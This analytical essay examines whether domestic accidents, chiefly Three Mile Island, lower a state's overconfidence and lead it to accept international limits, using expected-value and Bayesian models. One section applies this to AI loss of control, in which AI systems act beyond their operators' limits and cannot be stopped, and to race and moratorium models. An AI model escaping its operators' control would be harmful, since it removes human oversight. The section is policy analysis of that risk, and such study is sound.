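# Domestic accidents as correctives to national overconfidence about dangerous technology

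## Why a state's confidence in its own control matters for cooperation

National overconfidence is a government's belief that its own institutions control a dangerous technology better than the evidence warrants. A government that trusts its own reactors, laboratories or AI companies has little reason to accept international limits on them. An accident at home might correct this belief, but the correction may or may not lead to an agreement with other states. The history of nuclear power includes an example of each outcome.

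In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The United States changed how it regulated nuclear plants, but no treaty followed. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded, and its fallout drifted over much of Europe. Within five months, states had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping countries that suffer one. Flakus and Johnson, two officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), remark on how quickly this happened. Both accidents happened on a superpower's own soil, but they differed in other ways that might affect whether a treaty follows, including the size of the release, the number of countries it reached and the politics of the government responsible. We cannot tell from these two cases alone which difference mattered.

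Each was a domestic accident, meaning an unintended failure of a technology that a state, or a firm under its jurisdiction, was operating. The term applies wherever the harm falls, so Chernobyl was a domestic accident for the Soviet Union even though fallout landed in other countries. Damage in those countries is called transboundary harm. A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. Attribution is the explanation a state settles on afterwards, such as operator error, a faulty design, failures across its safety system or foreign interference. An accident works as a corrective only if it lowers unwarranted confidence and changes what the state does.

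### When a limit is worth accepting

Suppose a government is weighing a mutual limit on some technology, perhaps inspections or a ceiling on a risky activity. Let p be its own estimate of the chance of a disaster in its own programme, L the loss if the disaster happens, r the share of the risk that the agreement would remove, and C the cost of being bound. That cost includes secrets given up, slower progress and any lead over a rival that the state forgoes. Without the agreement the state expects to lose p × L. With it, the state expects to lose p × L × (1 − r) and pays C as well. It gains from signing when

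p × L × r > C

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss (L) of 1,000 units, and an agreement with a cost (C) of 20 units would remove half the risk (r). A government that puts the chance of disaster (p) at 10 per cent expects the agreement to prevent 50 units of loss, so it should sign. A government that puts the chance at 1 per cent expects it to prevent only 5, so it rationally refuses. The break-even estimate is C / (L × r), here 4 per cent. The refusal needn't involve bad faith or short-sightedness. If the true chance is 10 per cent, refusing leaves the second government worse off in expectation, but its only error is its estimate of p.

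A government can learn from an accident and still decline to sign, because the agreement's value has to pass a threshold. If its estimate of the risk rises from 1 to 3 per cent, the value triples to 15 but is still less than what the government would give up by signing. The same rise may easily justify reforms at home, which don't expose secrets to a rival or surrender a lead. The agreement's value also depends on r. If nobody can verify compliance, r is small, and even a badly frightened government gains little by signing.

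Research on environmental treaties describes a similar condition. In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) restate a theory they first published in 1994, in which a country's stance depends on its ecological vulnerability and the cost of cutting its pollution. Countries with high vulnerability and low costs push for strict rules, while those with low vulnerability and high costs are reluctant to accept them. The theory predicted most countries' positions on protecting the ozone layer, but on acid rain it worked well only for countries that pushed for strict rules. When Rowlands applied it to climate policy, 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted.

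That record is mixed, but Sprinz and Vaahtoranta add that a government might not respond to a vulnerability it has not yet perceived, which bears directly on p. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered. But because this case concerns damage that a country had failed to notice, it is weaker evidence about a country that had misjudged its own competence.

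### Fear of a rival's accidents

A state may also sign because it distrusts someone else's engineers. Let q be its estimate of the chance of a disaster in the rival's programme, and M the part of the resulting loss that would cross the border. If the agreement removes the same share of both risks, the condition becomes

(p × L + q × M) × r > C

The government that put its own risk at 1 per cent now has a second reason to sign. If it thinks the rival has a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, and that it would itself lose 400 units in that disaster, the agreement is worth (10 + 40) × 0.5, or 25 units, to it. That is more than the 20 units it gives up by signing, so it signs even though it still believes its own facilities are nearly flawless.

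A state worried only about its neighbour has good reason to want a notification agreement, in which states undertake to tell one another promptly about certain accidents, but much less reason to welcome foreign inspectors. Signing such an agreement is therefore poor evidence that a state doubts its own control. Better evidence would be what its officials said about their own system before and after an accident, and which duties they accepted for their own facilities.

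### Loss of control of AI

In artificial intelligence, the disaster at issue is usually loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot promptly stop it. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, found that some definitions of the term include failures that current systems already show, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. The definition a government uses affects what it can learn from an accident. If it reserves the term for the extreme case, it may see no reason to revise its p after a smaller incident.

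Many people who work on AI policy hope for a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a greater future danger credible. In the condition above, they hope it would raise p. Raising L is often not enough. Even if the loss were a hundred times larger, at 100,000 units, a government that puts its own risk at one in ten thousand would still value the agreement at only 5. Such a government expects its own laboratories to solve the problem, so it sees little need for a rival's help and suspects the rival's inspectors of spying. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)*, a study of how special chips might verify an AI agreement, also assumes that a serious effort at coordination is unlikely if the risk appears very low.

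Admitting the risk may not be enough either. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States estimates a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of the system. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China would build the system if the United States held back, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because that seems less risky than holding back.

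An agreement that cut the Chinese risk below 10 per cent would reverse the choice. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. But they assume that states are rational and well informed about the dangers, and this assumption fails when states are overconfident.

Two formal models show how cooperation depends on perceived risk. The first, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), has two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives A, the second receives B, and both pay a shared cost c if either accelerates. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) before subtracting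 c. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.25, that gain is 20. If both countries think c is less than 20, each accelerates whatever the other does. If both think c is more than 20, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too, so the two still need some way to trust each other.

In the model, both countries have the same estimate of c, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. A domestic accident may break that symmetry, since it could alarm one government and leave the other as confident as before. Suppose the alarmed country now puts c at 30 and the other puts it at 5. The confident country accelerates whatever the other does. Under the model's payoffs, the alarmed country then does best to accelerate too, because it will bear the shared cost either way. Alarming only one government is therefore not enough to stop either country from accelerating.

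Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. They set the value of winning the race safely at 1. Let D be the cost of losing control on that scale, h the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, W the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), σ the uncertainty about whether the technology is achievable, and k the state's chance of coming second if both sides pause. A state then does best to pause alongside a pausing rival when

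D ≥ (W / h) × (1 − e^(−h/σ)) × k − 1

For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with σ at 0.1 and the paper's figure of 15 per cent for h, the threshold is about 1.6: losing control must look at least 1.6 times as bad as winning looks good. To pause while the rival races, by a companion formula, D must reach about 8.9. Now give the state more faith in its own engineers and put h at 5 per cent. The threshold for a joint pause rises to about 2.9. (It would rise further, but in this model a less dangerous race also buys less speed.)

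Roussel and colleagues argue that decisions depend on how large the downside seems, and that it seems increasingly large. Their evidence is open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England and the government institutes founded around it. This evidence shows growing concern about AI in general, but a government can share that concern and still think its own companies are more careful than others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly conclude that cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race, but they leave open what would bring about that understanding.

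### From an accident to a lasting obligation

If a domestic accident is to supply that understanding and end in an agreement, events have to run roughly as follows:

1. A technology that the state or one of its firms operates fails, or nearly fails badly.
2. The state discloses the failure, or others detect it and force the disclosure.
3. The government attributes the failure to its own system. If it blames one careless operator or a saboteur, it has little reason to change its estimate of the next risk.
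4. Its confidence in its own control falls.
5. It changes rules, designs or institutions at home.
6. It accepts obligations that it shares with other states, including rivals.
7. It goes on complying after the alarm has faded.

The chain can break at any step, and some states reach the sixth step without the third and fourth because they fear a rival. The fifth step, reform at home, can also undo the sixth, agreement abroad. In the earlier example, the government faces a loss of 1,000 and a treaty costing 20. If an accident raises its estimate of the risk to 5 per cent, the treaty is worth 25, which is more than it costs. But if the government first carries out reforms that it believes have halved the risk, the treaty is worth only 12.5, and signing is no longer worthwhile. Reform can therefore substitute for agreement, and a government that trusts its repairs may end up about as confident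 as before the accident.

Compliance also depends on costs and vulnerability. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect a signatory with high costs and low vulnerability to comply poorly or not at all. Years without an accident will tend to make any state feel less vulnerable.

Political scientists have studied the early part of this chain for decades, mostly within single countries. In 1984, John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or powerful symbol that draws officials' attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Thomas Birkland co-wrote, gives Birkland's narrower 1997 definition. Under it, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm to a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. A near miss can qualify because it reveals possible harm,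 but an accident that a government hides from the public cannot.

Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention an event will get. Many disasters change little. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with American school shootings, which draw attention but seldom change policy. They also warn that a new law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone has learned from it, since many such laws only increase funding for existing programmes.

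Another of their findings complicates the third step. Events have more influence when they are sudden and seem unforeseeable, but officials can also attribute such a disaster to chance by claiming that nobody could have foreseen it.

Attention to a problem can change policy only during what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. Most windows close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that someone usually has to prepare the solution in advance, because attention tends to shift to another problem before officials can work out their options from scratch. When Chernobyl's reactor exploded, the IAEA already had guidelines from 1984 and 1985 on mutual assistance and on reporting releases that cross borders, which gave treaty drafters a text to start from. Kingdon developed these ideas from policymaking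 in Washington, but a treaty needs the window to be open in several capitals at once, and an accident in one country may open it only there.

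## How much one accident should change confidence, and how much it does

An accident can occupy officials for weeks without changing what they believe about the next one. How much their beliefs should change depends on how surprising the accident was, given what they thought beforehand. That is usually hard to determine because governments seldom put a number on their confidence, though one agency did so for nuclear power in the United States.

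### An illustrative calculation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team couldn't base the estimate on past meltdowns, because commercial reactors of the type it studied had run for a combined 200 years or so without one. Instead, it used data on smaller failures. The team drew event trees, which start from a single fault, such as a burst pipe, and branch each time a safety system works or fails. It also drew fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the broken parts, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it.

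Rasmussen's team acknowledged that its accident probabilities might be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction, and that nobody could prove the analysis covered every route to an accident, though it thought a significant omission unlikely. According to a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, the summary presented its very low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified. Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the agency set up an outside review in 1977. Even so, the estimate rested on far more analysis than the one made in 1957. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, officials that year polled experts and put the chance of a much worse accident, in which the emergency cooling and the containment also failed, at around one in a million per reactor-year.

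Suppose, purely for illustration, that in early 1979 the US government considers only two possibilities. Either the rate in WASH-1400 is right, or the true rate is 1 in 1,000, which is twenty times worse. The government gives the low rate a 90 per cent chance of being right. American reactors have by then run for about 450 reactor-years. If melts occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is

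1 − e^(−rate × reactor-years)

This comes to about 0.022 under the low rate and 0.36 under the high one. Then a core melts, which was about 16 times as likely under the high rate. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the government should divide its odds on the low rate by 16. Those odds were 9 to 1 and are now about 0.55 to 1, so its belief in the low rate falls from 90 to about 36 per cent.

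The figure of 450 reactor-years is an assumption, extrapolated from the roughly 200 accumulated by 1975 and the roughly 50 plants then running. The result hardly depends on it, since belief falls to 35 per cent with 400 reactor-years. Using the probability of exactly one melt instead of at least one gives 41 per cent. The choice of rival rate matters more. If the alternative to 1 in 20,000 is only 1 in 4,000, the top of the team's range, the same melt lowers belief to about 65 per cent.

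For a fleet of 100 reactors, one accident raises the government's estimate of the chance of a melt in the coming year from 1.4 per cent to 6.3 per cent. The break-even estimate in the earlier treaty example was 4 per cent. If we use the annual chance of a melt as p in that example, one accident is enough to make the government sign a treaty it would otherwise have refused.

Years without an accident should change confidence much less than an accident does. The 200 clean reactor-years before 1975 should have raised confidence in the low rate from 90 per cent to only about 92 per cent, since even at the high rate there was an 82 per cent chance of such a record. After the accident, the government would need about 2,900 further reactor-years without a melt, or 29 years with 100 reactors, to return from 36 to 90 per cent on operating experience alone. If a government feels reassured after five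 quiet years, it has either found other evidence, such as convincing repairs, or forgotten the accident too quickly.

### When a government may discount its own accident

Few governments would reason this way, because an accident comes with an explanation. Suppose investigators trace the melt to a peculiar fault that engineers have since repaired. The government puts 80 per cent weight on the view that the accident therefore says nothing about the general rate. It keeps its old belief with that weight and adopts the revised one with the remaining 20 per cent:

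0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 36 ≈ 79

Belief in the low rate now falls only to about 79 per cent, and the estimated chance of a melt in the coming year rises to 2.4 per cent, still below the treaty's break-even point. These results also depend on the starting level of confidence.

| Belief in the low rate before the melt | After the melt, no discount | After the melt, 80 per cent discount |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 41% |
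| 90% | 36% | 79% |
| 99% | 86% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.6% |

A government that was 99.9 per cent confident its reactors were safe can apply Bayes' theorem correctly after an accident and remain almost as confident. If it made a mistake, it did so before the accident, by claiming more certainty than 200 reactor-years of operation and a set of fault trees could justify.

Giving an accident less weight may be reasonable if the fault was in a component that only one plant used, independent inspectors have checked the other plants, and tests show that the repair works. It may also be reasonable if the risk study had already listed this route to a meltdown and given it a sensible probability, since the accident may then have been bad luck. Ignoring such facts would be a mistake too.

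But any accident looks peculiar once investigators describe it in enough detail. Suppose the high rate is the true one and arises from 20 different defects, each equally likely to cause a melt. Repairing the one that did so improves the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,053. The repair is real, yet nearly all the danger remains. What matters is whether the accident reveals something about how defects arise and go unnoticed. If the risk study had missed this route altogether, it has probably missed others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a later risk study, NUREG-1150, described failures that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking seals on coolant pumps and single causes that disable several systems at once. (The same experience also revealed new ways to recover from a developing accident, so not all the surprises were bad.)

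Blaming an operator, like blaming a valve, justifies treating an accident as isolated only if the failure had no wider cause. The inquiry into Three Mile Island, for example, found wider causes of the operators' mistakes in training, control-room design and the regulator.

One sign that a special cause is an excuse is that the government finds one after every accident. Suppose a second melt follows within another 450 reactor-years, and the government again finds a special cause and applies the same 80 per cent discount. It would still give the low rate a probability of 67 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without the discounts. Another check is to imagine the same accident, with the same evidence about its cause, in a rival's reactor. If officials would have said that it exposed the rival's whole system, they should draw the same conclusion about their own.

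### Learning from failure in rockets and hospitals

That double standard is familiar in psychology. According to attribution theory, which studies how people explain events, people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the people themselves. If governments do the same, they will probably learn less from a domestic accident than the calculation requires. Nobody has run an experiment on governments, but researchers have studied organisations and individuals that fail more often.

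The best-known evidence of learning comes from spaceflight. Madsen and Desai (2010) concluded in *Failing to Learn?* that organisations that launch rockets learn more from failures than from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had already had failures were less likely to fail in future than those that had had none. A year later, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success. If they kept 89 per cent each year, a little under a third of the lesson from a failure would remain after ten years. This matters for an agreement that has to last after alarm about an accident has faded.

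These results depend on a common statistical method that has a serious flaw. Researchers estimate how an attempt's chance of failing varies with the number of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests the method on random data in which every attempt has the same 1 per cent chance of failing, so no learning occurs. The method should find statistically significant learning in these data one time in twenty by chance, but it does so far more often.

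This pattern comes partly from how the calculation is set up. When attempts are grouped by the number of failures before them, each completed group is a run of successes that ends in a failure. The failure therefore always comes when the group's count of successes is highest. As a result, the calculation shows risk rising as successes accumulate and dropping after each failure, as if the failure had made the next attempt safer.

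When applied to American hospitals' liver transplant records, the standard method showed strong learning from patients who died within a day of surgery, but it showed about twice as much learning when deaths were assigned at random. The paper's simpler test, on 111,719 transplants from 1989 to 2011, showed that a death did not make the next patient at the same centre safer. That patient's risk of dying within a day was, if anything, about 0.7 percentage points higher, against a normal risk of just over 1 per cent. Earlier deaths made no clear difference. The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that used the suspect method. Their other controls might have reduced the problem, so the criticism doesn't refute their finding, but the finding is much less secure than it looked in 2010.

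In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) looked more closely at whose failures surgeons learn from. They followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts from 1999 to 2009 as they took up a new bypass operation that leaves the heart beating. They analysed 6,516 operations and counted a death in hospital, which happened in about 3 per cent of cases, as a failure. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, for lasting differences between surgeons and hospitals, and for improvements over time.

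For each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients, the odds that the next patient would die were about 19 per cent higher. For each earlier death among the patients of colleagues at the same hospital, the odds were about 3.5 per cent lower, though this result was statistically weak. Neither colleagues' successes nor outcomes at other hospitals made a measurable difference. KC et al. suggest that surgeons blamed their own failures on circumstances and so didn't look for lessons in them, but had no data on what the surgeons thought.

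They too used running totals of successes and failures. The flaw in that method tends to make people look as if they learn from failure, so it cannot easily explain why surgeons did worse after their own failures. It might still make that finding look more certain than it is. The finding about colleagues deserves less trust because it is weaker and is the kind of result the flaw tends to produce.

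The study also found that a surgeon's own failures did less harm as the surgeon's successes and colleagues' failures accumulated. One proposed reason is that people with a good record find a failure less threatening and can more easily admit their part in it. But a more recent study of 307 heart surgeons in California, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Clark University, found that surgeons did learn from their own failures up to a threshold and then stopped. The threshold was higher for surgeons with a higher perceived ability to learn. These studies do not settle whether a person's first few failures help or hurt, but none gives reason to expect that people will learn from failure automatically.

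Organisations can also suppress evidence of failure. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually answered 2 to 5 per cent, but said that 70 to 90 per cent were treated as blameworthy. Staff who expect blame have good reason not to report failures, so leaders may never see the evidence that should change their minds.

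### Near misses

If serious accidents are too rare to learn from, near misses might serve instead, and in principle they are excellent evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that ten near misses occur for every core melt. Under the two rates used above, near misses would occur once in 2,000 reactor-years or once in 100. Seeing at least one within 100 reactor-years is about 13 times as likely under the high rate, and should cut confidence in the low rate from 90 per cent to about 41 per cent. A near miss can therefore be almost as informative as the meltdown in the earlier example, years sooner and with almost no harm.

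In practice people often draw the opposite conclusion. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers judge a near miss by its outcome and count it as a success. In one of their experiments, all participants received the same data on how often a system failed, but only one group read about earlier near misses. They found that knowing about near misses led people to take more risk.

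In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated little. A few months later, foam broke off Columbia, and this time the shuttle was destroyed and its crew of seven died. An inquiry then produced 29 recommendations. The hazard had been much the same on both flights. Desai, in the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), attributes the different responses to NASA having classed the first flight as a success and the second as a failure.

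Describing a near miss differently can change its effect. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate the danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The first interpretation seems to come more naturally. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, reports that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

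Sometimes people are right to be reassured by an accident. If engineers designed a barrier to stop a fault and it did so with room to spare, the event is evidence that the barrier works, even though it also shows that the fault can happen. If the outcome depended on the wind direction or on someone happening to walk past a gauge, the event is not reassuring. Officials who say after an incident that "the system worked" are claiming that a barrier worked as designed, and an investigator can usually check that.

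### From surgeons and rocket makers to governments

It is uncertain how much of this applies to states, partly because they have so little experience to learn from. About 9 per cent of the rocket launches in Madsen and Desai's study failed, and the average surgeon in Massachusetts performed about 90 of the operations in a decade. A country may have one reactor meltdown in a generation. No statistical study of governments could have samples this large, and a government has little chance to discover that its first explanation of an accident was wrong.

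The studies also measure whether later launches succeed or later patients live, which corresponds to domestic reform rather than to confidence. A surgeon can change a technique without becoming less confident, and a regulator can order better valves while still believing that its country runs the world's safest reactors. Birkland's research on disasters has a similar limit because it mostly tracks attention and legislation. The near-miss experiments come closer to measuring judgement, but they concern individuals making a choice in a controlled setting.

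In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) examined five areas of the nuclear relationship between the superpowers, including the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them and their spread to other countries. He found different degrees of learning in each. He drew on the work of Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who distinguished single-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects its methods but keeps its goals and assumptions, from double-loop learning, in which it also questions the assumptions. Retraining reactor operators is single-loop learning. Only double-loop learning, such as doubting whether the country's own institutions can be trusted to notice the next problem, corrects national overconfidence.

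Learning can also make a state more confident. In one of Nye's examples, the US Air Force concluded that keeping rail-mobile missiles in garrisons might be safe enough after it saw the Soviet Union do the same. Neither an accident nor a treaty prompted this conclusion.

People within a state can also learn different things from the same accident. KC and colleagues make this point about hospitals, where a death may leave one surgeon performing worse and that surgeon's colleagues performing better. They speculate that a company that keeps the managers responsible for a failure might learn less from it than one that replaces them. Nye similarly argues that shifts in political power determine whose learning matters in a state. An engineer who has concluded that the reactors are unsafe affects national policy only if someone with authority listens or the engineer's allies take office. The average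 belief across a government can stay the same while the people who hold the pessimistic view gain the power to act on it.

Nye also argues that learning and international regimes (the rules and expectations that states share) influence each other. If this applies to accidents, a government could join an agreement before it becomes less confident in its own safety. It might sign a modest reporting agreement because it fears its neighbour's reactors, and its ministers might then learn of near misses at home because the agreement requires reporting them.

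## Three Mile Island: reform at home without a treaty

After the Three Mile Island accident, the United States changed how it trained reactor operators, planned for emergencies and inspected plants, but it accepted no new obligation to other states. The fullest early account of what went wrong comes from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which President Jimmy Carter set up two weeks after the accident. Most people call it the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, the mathematician and Dartmouth College president John Kemeny.

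### From a stopped pump to a melted core

The plant's Unit 2 used two separate loops of water. Water in the first loop carried heat from the uranium core to the steam generators, where it boiled water in the second loop to make steam that drove a turbine. High pressure kept the first loop's water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, which normally held water with steam above it, controlled that pressure.

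At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the second loop stopped. The steam generators soon had no water to boil, so the first loop grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay kept the core producing about 6 per cent as much heat as before, so it still needed cooling.

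Five seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Water escaped for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the first loop lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity.

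Emergency pumps started automatically after two minutes and forced in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Within minutes the operators cut this to less than 100. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, they did so because no instrument measured the water level around the core. They relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, a tank they had been trained not to let fill completely because they would then struggle to control the pressure. The level was rising only because steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water up into the tank, and the reactor had far too little water. According to figures in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the loop was at one stage losing more than 800 gallons a minute and gaining 50.

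Other signs pointed to a leak, including a hot drain pipe below the valve and water collecting in the basement. But the pipe had run hot before, because a valve had leaked slightly for some time. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell over two and a half hours behind. The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, so the operators switched them off. The top of the core boiled dry, and the metal tubes around the fuel reacted with steam, gave off hydrogen and broke up.

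Someone finally shut a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., but the operators did not turn the emergency water back up for almost another hour. In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission could only estimate the damage, and cited an NRC study's estimate of zero to a few tons of liquefied fuel. When workers opened the reactor in the 1980s, they found that about half the core had melted. Most of the reforms were already under way before anyone had this evidence, the strongest yet, of how badly control had failed.

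Disclosure was quick but confused. A Harrisburg radio station broke the story at 8:25 that morning. The plant's owner played the accident down on the first day, although the Kemeny Commission found no systematic cover-up. The NRC needed about two days to understand how serious the accident was. On the third day, some of its officials misread a burst of radiation and recommended an evacuation. Others then wrongly warned that hydrogen inside the reactor might explode. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area.

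Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people around the plant received about 1 millirem on average, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Operators at another plant had made almost the same mistake eighteen months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators shut a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious followed.

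Several people understood what might have happened, but none of their warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memorandum that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. An NRC official pointed out the danger in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, worked out why the gauge misled operators. In a publication on the event, the NRC classified it as a "valve malfunction" and left out what the operators had done. One NRC inspector pressed the matter for about five months without result. A week before the accident, the inspector took it directly to two of the agency's commissioners, who thought the complaint worth pursuing.

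Davis-Besse fits the research on near misses, which finds that people judge an event by its harmless outcome. But the individuals who studied it closely drew the right conclusion, and their organisations had no procedure for passing their warnings to the operators who needed them. Both the manufacturer and the regulator had investigated, so a government that asked whether its system examined such events would have been reassured.

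### What the Kemeny Commission blamed

The 12 commissioners included a state governor, a trade union president, a sociologist, a professor of nuclear engineering and a resident of nearby Middletown. With a staff of more than 60 and the power to compel testimony, they held 12 days of public hearings and took over 150 formal depositions in six months. They didn't examine the whole industry, and they declined to decide whether the country should keep building reactors.

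The NRC's own inspection office had blamed the operators, concluding that there would have been no accident if they had followed the procedures for a loss of coolant. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators could have prevented it, but pointed out that they had no reason to turn to those procedures because for more than two hours they did not know they were losing coolant. It traced their mistakes to poor training, confusing instructions, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on earlier lessons. Given these deficiencies, it judged an accident like this one "eventually inevitable".

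The commission also attributed the accident partly to overconfidence. After years without evidence that a nuclear plant had hurt a member of the public, it found, "the belief that nuclear power plants are sufficiently safe grew into a conviction." The commission thought this explained why people had not taken steps that could have prevented the accident. It also found evidence that the NRC had neglected emergency planning partly because the agency trusted its reactor safeguards and partly because it did not want to worry the public. The agency required a plan for only two miles around Three Mile Island, but during the accident its officials were considering evacuations out to 20 miles.

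Regulators already had information that should have lowered their confidence. WASH-1400, the 1975 risk study, had found that small leaks were much more likely than a break in a huge pipe and could be just as damaging. The commission concluded from the study's figures that American reactors had run long enough for such an accident to be expected. It presumably meant a small leak, since the study's estimated meltdown rate made a meltdown very unlikely in that time. The NRC had not used the study systematically when reviewing reactor designs. It concentrated on large breaks, which automatic equipment would have to handle, and gave little thought to slow leaks, which operators would have to diagnose.

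Some officials revised their view of their own system. Roger Mattson, who ran the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, testified that the agency had thought of the operator as "a force for good" who could only improve matters. A leader of the industry's new safety institute later told the NRC that companies had equated safety with regulatory compliance. These statements are better evidence of a correction than a new rule would be, because the speakers admitted a mistaken belief about their own system.

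Others found the same facts reassuring. Thomas Pigford, the commission's nuclear engineer, wrote separately that in 480 reactor-years commercial nuclear power had caused no identifiable physical harm to the public, and that nothing in the investigation justified curtailing it. He had a point, because the plant's cooling system, tanks and buildings had together kept in almost all the radioactive iodine. Yet the commission could not be certain that the building and the rock beneath would have held if the core had melted through the reactor vessel, although its calculations suggested they probably would have.

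In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader made the opposite complaint, that the commission had avoided clear answers and left the industry relieved. The commission did leave the largest question, whether to keep building reactors, to politicians.

### New rules and a club of operators

The NRC paused new operating licences for about a year. It then required better operator training, clearer instruments and improved plant equipment. Plants had to report significant events immediately and practise for emergencies with state and local agencies. The NRC also expanded its resident inspector programme so that each plant had at least two inspectors who lived nearby and worked only there.

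The government rejected the commission's most drastic proposal, to replace the NRC's five-member leadership with a single administrator from outside. The commission had warned that technical repairs would achieve little if the same organisations carried them out with the same attitudes. In the terms that Nye borrowed, it wanted double-loop learning, in which an organisation questions its assumptions, but much of the reform was single-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects errors without questioning those assumptions.

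In a less familiar change, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. By 1991, INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It had no legal authority and worked through peer pressure. Its teams include experienced staff on loan from other companies, and the utilities lent it more than 600 people in 2006, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). A team compares the plant with standards that often exceed the legal minimum, lists what must improve, gives an overall numerical grade and briefs the company's chief executive. INPO now also monitors plants' performance data between visits, according to its executive Jeff Place in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff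 Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

If a company does not respond, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and finally suspend its membership. Suspension would make it hard for the company to buy insurance, and by 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend anyone. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also reads INPO's evaluations and looks for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed insurance rates among the reasons INPO works, along with grades, confidentiality and pressure from the rest of the industry.

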